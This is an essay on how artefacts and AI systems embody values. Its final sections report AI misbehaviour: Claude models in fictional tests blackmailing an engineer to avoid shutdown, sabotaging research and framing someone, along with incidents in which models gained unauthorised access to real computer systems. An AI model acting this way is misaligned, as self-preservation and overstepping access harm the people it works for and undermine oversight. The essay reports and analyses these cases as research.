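People can change an embodied value they know nothing about, so a value that is hard to identify need not be hard to change. The converse does not follow either. For example, a maintenance worker might saw the bars off a bench because they have rusted, without knowing that the council installed them to stop homeless people from sleeping there. The bench can no longer serve that purpose, so even on the intentional account it no longer embodies hostility to homeless people. The intentional account also implies that the bench has gained no new value, because the worker was thinking only about rust.

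People can also know an artefact's original purpose without being able to change that purpose. The Delta Commission recorded its reasoning about the Dutch dykes, and no later government can alter what the commission intended.

In practice, though, people seldom correct what they do not notice. Miller, assuming for the sake of argument that Winner's story about Moses is true, says that an openly political attempt to restrict Black people's access to the beaches would probably have met opposition, while building low bridges avoided the usual political checks.

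In such cases, people need to notice the effect, not the intention. Passengers who cannot reach a beach can demand a better bus service without knowing what Moses wanted. Likewise, the shop employees who filmed HP's webcam could see that it failed to follow one of them without knowing its designers' motives.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. While it is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

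Better records of designers' intentions would help with Klenk's problem but not with Collingridge's dilemma, because designers cannot record effects they do not foresee. The dilemma also affects Klenk's own account, since engineers can measure what a product enables people to do today but not what it will enable when its users and their surroundings have changed.

A small trial can sometimes reveal a problem early. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) mentions Google Glass, a computer with a camera that people wear like glasses. When a small number of people tried it, others felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not collecting information. This suggested that privacy is about how comfortable people feel in a shared space, as well as what happens to their data. But a small trial is unlikely to reveal effects that depend on large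 numbers of users, such as many of the effects of social media.

### Stairs, roads and old software

Pitt claims that calling artefacts value-laden means only that people made decisions in producing them. Miller argues that a decision built into a durable technology, such as a road or a bridge, is different because it can continue to affect people after its makers have died and society has rejected their views.

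One of Miller's examples is the New York subway, which has many staircases, few lifts, and columns that leave only narrow passages along some platforms. The original builders could have made the system accessible to disabled people. Miller says that to do so now, engineers would have to dig out much of it again and move water, electricity and communications lines, which he considers practically impossible. That may be too strong, since a city can rebuild one station at a time, but disabled passengers have to wait while it does.

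He also cites Anique Hommels's study of Maastricht, where a polluting highway cut through the city and an attempt to replace it with a tunnel failed. The highway was part of the local traffic system, and changing it also meant dealing with legal rules, drivers' habits and plans for the rest of the city. These obstacles delayed the tunnel, but Maastricht eventually got one.

Both problems were hard to correct, but neither involved a hidden value. Anyone can see that a wheelchair user cannot get down a flight of stairs, and people in Maastricht wanted the tunnel because they knew the highway polluted the city.

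Old software, by contrast, is harder to change when programmers don't know why it was written as it was. Miller quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky on how a simple function that displays a window can grow to two pages of code. The extra lines correct faults that people discovered only through use, such as one that occurred when a user pulled out a floppy disk too soon. A later programmer who does not know what a line is for cannot safely delete it, and one who rewrites the function from scratch may repeat the old mistakes.

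Organisations therefore keep some very old systems. In 2015, a Commodore Amiga computer from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The person who had programmed it as a high-school student still occasionally maintained it. A replacement would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

In these cases, people mostly lose technical knowledge. But if a forgotten line of code helped decide who could get a loan, an unfair rule could survive for the same reason the floppy disk correction did.

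These examples show that artefacts can keep effects in place for a long time, which a defender of neutrality can accept. The practical difficulty they show is one of expense, since a city can replace a staircase if it is willing to pay. Klenk describes a different difficulty, which is that nobody can change what the architect intended.

### Designing for changing values

Designers can try to make later corrections easier. An early proposal, *Design for value change* (2018), points out that value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change while people use a technology. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe several such changes. A value can become relevant to a technology after people have started using it, as health did when studies linked wind turbine noise to health problems. A value's priority can also change, as when car designers first focused on protecting drivers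 and passengers and later paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists.

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three design strategies. People can alter an adaptable product, such as an app with adjustable settings. A product that is flexible in use lets people use it differently without altering it, such as a thermostat that residents can adjust by hand. A value-robust product still serves the relevant values well enough if people come to rank or understand those values differently.

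Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest finding a value-robust design by scoring the options under several sets of values and choosing the one with the best average. Suppose a housing association scores two heating systems out of ten. System A scores 10 if low cost matters most and 5 if low emissions matter most, while system B scores 7 in both cases. The averages are 7.5 and 7, so the association should choose A. But they also say that a robust design should remain "good enough" if priorities change. If residents would not accept a score below 6, only B is good enough in both cases, even though A has the higher average. A simple average also treats both sets of priorities as equally likely, which the association may have no reason to believe.

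The energy supply shows how hard it can be to fit new values into an old system. According to Delft Design for Values, engineers developed the present centralised system when there was little interest in sustainability. Some neighbourhoods now want to supply their own energy, but the infrastructure is not suited to this. Local supply also raises a question of fairness, because the residents involved are mostly highly educated, and people have to share the costs and benefits of energy projects. It is unclear whether the new values can fit into the old system or the whole system will have to change. In the same interview, van de Poel says he would like such systems to be flexible enough to change with the times, and asks how designers can make room for changing values.

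He also asks whether some values should never change. Adaptability can be harmful when the original value was a good one. If villagers could easily lower a dyke, they might do so for a better view after a few dry years. Users who can tighten their privacy settings can often loosen them too. The designer of an adaptable product therefore has to decide which features later users should be able to change.

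Much of the research so far tracks changing values. ValueMonitor, an online tool, traces values in written sources, including values the writers do not name. TU Delft's *Coping with new values in the energy transition* (2022) reports how often studies of the energy transition mentioned different values. Economic viability appeared from the beginning, while justice and fairness appeared later and less often. *Value Change Sensitive Design* proposes monitoring values throughout a technology's life, including maintenance. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* announces a white paper with practical examples for designers.

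The counts measure what researchers wrote about, not whether any energy system became fairer. To test the design strategies, researchers would have to follow adaptable and ordinary products for years and compare the cost of correcting each kind when people's values changed.

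## How the accounts apply to AI systems

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Union published four ethical principles for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. A year later, van de Poel asked how anyone could verify that an AI system respects such values. Neither the designers' aims nor the results of use are enough, and the results aren't available until people use the system. He therefore extended the intentional account from single artefacts to whole AI systems.

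He did not want to treat AI systems as moral agents. He argued that if a code of ethics requires respect for human autonomy, we need to be able to distinguish a person's autonomy from a machine's.

### Five components

Van de Poel treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system with two extra components. Older systems, such as railways, consist of artefacts, people and the rules people follow, which he calls institutions. AI systems also contain artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own and adapt to their surroundings. The second extra component is technical norms, the rules in computer code that regulate those agents.

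Suppose a hospital uses a program to assign beds, and wants it to treat patients fairly:

| Component | Example in the hospital | When it embodies fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | The screen that shows the waiting list | If its designers made it for fairness and proper use serves fairness as a result |
| Institutions | A rule that the sickest patients come first | If people made the rule for fairness and following it serves fairness as a result |
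| People | The nurses | Never, because people have values but do not embody them |
| Artificial agents | The program that assigns the beds | If its designers made it for fairness and it serves fairness as a result |
| Technical norms | Code that stops the program from using patients' incomes | If its designers wrote it for fairness and running it serves fairness as a result |

Van de Poel counts unwritten customs as institutions. For example, pedestrians in busy cities keep to the right, and he says this custom embodies something like convenience, because people adopt it at least partly for that reason. But a custom can also spread because people copy each other. Saying that they designed it uses "designed" more loosely than usual, and makes the intentional account look more like Heyndels's view that functions can arise without a plan.

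### When the whole system embodies a value

Van de Poel extends the account to AI systems by saying that a system embodies a value if it serves the value because of components that people designed for that value. The other components need not embody it. Requiring people to have designed the whole system for the value would exclude most AI systems, since most develop gradually from older systems and nobody designs them in their entirety.

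If the hospital's program is biased but one nurse corrects its list every evening, the patients get fair treatment. The system still does not embody fairness, because the nurse is acting on her own values. If the hospital then makes it a rule that a nurse must check the list for unfair decisions, the system does embody fairness, even though the program is still biased. This distinction is sensible because the rule would also apply to the nurse's successor, who might not share her sense of fairness.

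To verify that a system embodies fairness, an investigator has to find out which components make it fair and what their designers intended. Klenk's problem can therefore arise several times in one system. It is usually less serious for rules than for objects, because people who make rules have to tell others about them and often explain them.

### Disembodying

Artificial agents can also change after their designers finish them. Van de Poel says that an agent "disembodies" a value it originally embodied if it adapts so that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances.

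The hospital's program might learn that patients who live alone stay longer, because nobody can look after them at home. If it has a target for freeing beds quickly, it may start to put these patients last. The program would then no longer embody fairness, even though its designers still want it to be fair and the screen looks the same. An inspector who approved the program could be wrong about it a few months later.

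On the intentional account, the program has lost a good value without gaining a bad one, because nobody designed it to disadvantage people who live alone. Van de Poel also says agents that learn values from their surroundings embody none at first and may pick up bad ones as well as good ones.

He suggests that designers limit how agents can adapt, monitor them in use and redesign them when necessary. They could also prevent the system from changing some technical norms. But a fixed norm can fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a program that has no access to patients' incomes may still learn to use their postcodes as a substitute.

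Some of van de Poel's remarks describe the technology of 2020. He wrote that it was not possible to give artificial agents anything like ethical sensitivity. He also thought that somebody had to translate rules for people into code before those rules could regulate artificial agents. Developers now give language models instructions in ordinary sentences and train them to discuss ethical dilemmas. This does not show that the models have intentions or consciousness, which van de Poel thought artificial agents would lack for the foreseeable future.

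### Machines that choose

Van de Poel's case against neutrality applies equally well to a dyke and an AI system. But *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) argues that people can build a richer set of values into AI systems than into simpler artefacts. People can ask whether an AI system is compassionate, meaning how it would treat people in many different situations, whereas they can ask at most whether somebody designed a car compassionately. If compassion is a disposition that shows across many situations, no single decision can establish that a system has it.

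Swoboda and Lauwaert argue against Pitt by pointing to artificial agents' ability to choose. Pitt defines values as endorsements that move people to act, and a bridge endorses nothing. An artificial agent, however, has a goal, ranks its options and picks the one it ranks highest. Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that the agent itself embodies a moral value if it ranks its options using a model of morality and reliably chooses accordingly.

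They do not claim that such an agent is conscious or has desires. They rely on the philosopher James Moor's 2006 distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine, an implicit agent, gives customers correct information because its programmers designed it to, but it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral ideas and uses them to choose what to do.

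Their evidence comes from experiments that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games in which the player reads a scene, chooses an action and collects achievements. In one scene, a villain with a rifle announces that he will kill the player, then turns to face a newcomer with a revolver. The player can shoot the villain, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating the villain is an achievement, so an agent trained only to collect achievements has an incentive to shoot.

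Pan's team added an "artificial conscience" to one such agent. This is a language model, trained on people's judgements about everyday moral situations, that scores how immoral each available action is. The higher the score, the less reward the agent expects from the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 10 points from shooting and 8 from kicking, and the conscience lowers these to 5 and 7. The agent will then kick.

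The agent with the conscience behaved better than a similar agent without it in ten categories of wrongdoing, and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the conscience may not have learned to classify white lies as wrong, but they did not have the data to check. Pan's team also instructed the language model GPT-4 to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. With these instructions it did slightly worse on deception and better in every other category. It behaved best when the team also told it not to care about achievements.

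The experiments show that designers can change an agent's choices by adding a moral model or moral instructions, but not that the resulting choices were good. An agent that kills less often than before may still kill often. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe the decisions as "consistently aligned" with moral value, which is more than these comparisons can show.

Swoboda and Lauwaert's requirements for an agent also raise a problem. A model of morality is not enough, because a programmer could reverse the conscience's scores and make the agent prefer the worst action, so they also require reliably good choices. But the cash machine reliably gives correct information, and they deny that it embodies honesty. This fits badly with their test for neutrality. A technology fails that test if its design makes results that favour a value likely, so the cash machine is not neutral, whether or not it represents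 honesty.

Pitt could also reply that ranking an action is different from endorsing it. The conscience reproduces the judgements of the people who labelled its training examples, so he could say the values belong to those people. His reply is more convincing for GPT-4 than for the agent with the conscience, because anyone who controls GPT-4's instructions can replace them with an order to be ruthless. On van de Poel's account, the instructions could count as a technical norm, in which case the whole system would embody the value even if the language model does not.

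*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) also distinguishes an AI system that shares people's values because it is a moral agent from one that people have given a framework of values to follow. The agents in Pan's games are at most the second kind. Even a moral agent might have values that differ from ours. Klenk avoids the issue because an account based on affordances can explain the moral importance of AI without assuming that it has intentions or moral beliefs.

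### Published intentions

Klenk's opacity objection depends on designers' intentions being hard to recover, but some AI companies now publish their intentions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude language models. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends the models to have, and the company uses it to train them.

Its competitor OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

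These documents are evidence about the first condition of the intentional account, that somebody designed the artefact for the value. They are better evidence than most design briefs, which companies often keep private. Anthropic's constitution also helps when designers disagree, because although many people contributed to it, the company treats it as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. If the councillors who ordered the divided bench had adopted such a document, a historian would know which of their reasons was official.

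The documents leave some doubt about intentions. A company may have aims it does not publish, and commercial aims can influence training. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). So a reader can know which values the designers intended without knowing which ones the models embody.

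### Whether training produces the intended values

The intentional account also requires that an artefact serve the value because of how people designed it. Engineers can check a dyke's height and strength against a drawing, but they cannot check a language model this way because they do not write its behaviour line by line. They train it on many examples and then test what it does.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure in Anthropic's earlier Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes chose to do serious harm in pursuit of a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose to do harm in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

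Training an AI model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar situations reduced its rate of harmful choices only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on situations like the tests did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

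This is evidence about the second condition, that the artefact must serve the value. It also shows how testers can misjudge that condition. If developers train a model on situations like those in the test, a good score may show only that the model behaves well in those situations. To test for a disposition such as compassion, testers need situations unlike those in training.

Kutasov and colleagues also provide evidence about the third condition, that the artefact serves the value because people designed it to. They left out steps in preparing the advice examples to see which steps mattered. In the last step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The good behaviour therefore depended on a step that the researchers had included to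 bring Claude closer to the constitution, whereas the repainted toys were safe by luck.

Claude did the rewriting that made the difference, which is awkward for van de Poel's view that artificial agents cannot embed values in other things. Van de Poel could answer that the researchers embedded the value, since they decided what Claude should do and why, much as an architect designs a house without laying the bricks.

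In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. So the published intentions can help produce the intended behaviour, but a model that still blackmails people in almost a fifth of the tests does not reliably serve the values in the constitution.

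The researchers think earlier models blackmailed people largely because their safety training had gaps. They suggest that in situations this training did not cover, the models fell back on what they had learned from other texts, including science fiction about dangerous machines. If so, nobody designed the models to blackmail people, and on the intentional account the models did not embody blackmail as a disvalue. Heyndels could still count it against them as an unintended function.

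The researchers caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations, so a model that never misbehaves in them could still misbehave elsewhere. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about Anthropic's training in general. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

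The second condition requires an artefact to serve a value only in suitable circumstances, so a dyke can embody safety without stopping fires. But people use a general assistant for medical questions, programming, family quarrels and much else. If it is honest only in conversations like those it was trained on, it does not serve honesty across its proper use.

It can also be hard to decide which circumstances are suitable. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A setup mistake had connected the models to the internet, and the company had deliberately turned off some of their safeguards. As with van de Poel's self-driving car, exceptional circumstances may explain part of what went wrong. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) also attributes the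 incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the internet connection would not remove these tendencies from the models.

Testing may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what the model writes may therefore miss why it acted. His team is developing ways to inspect the model's internal activity.

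Many ordinary artefacts, such as kettles, work in ways that are easy to understand, but their designers' reasons are lost. Anthropic has published its reasons for Claude's design, but even its own researchers have difficulty finding out how the model works. This difficulty remains under Klenk's account, because investigators who ignore intentions still need to know what the model will enable people to do in situations nobody has tested.
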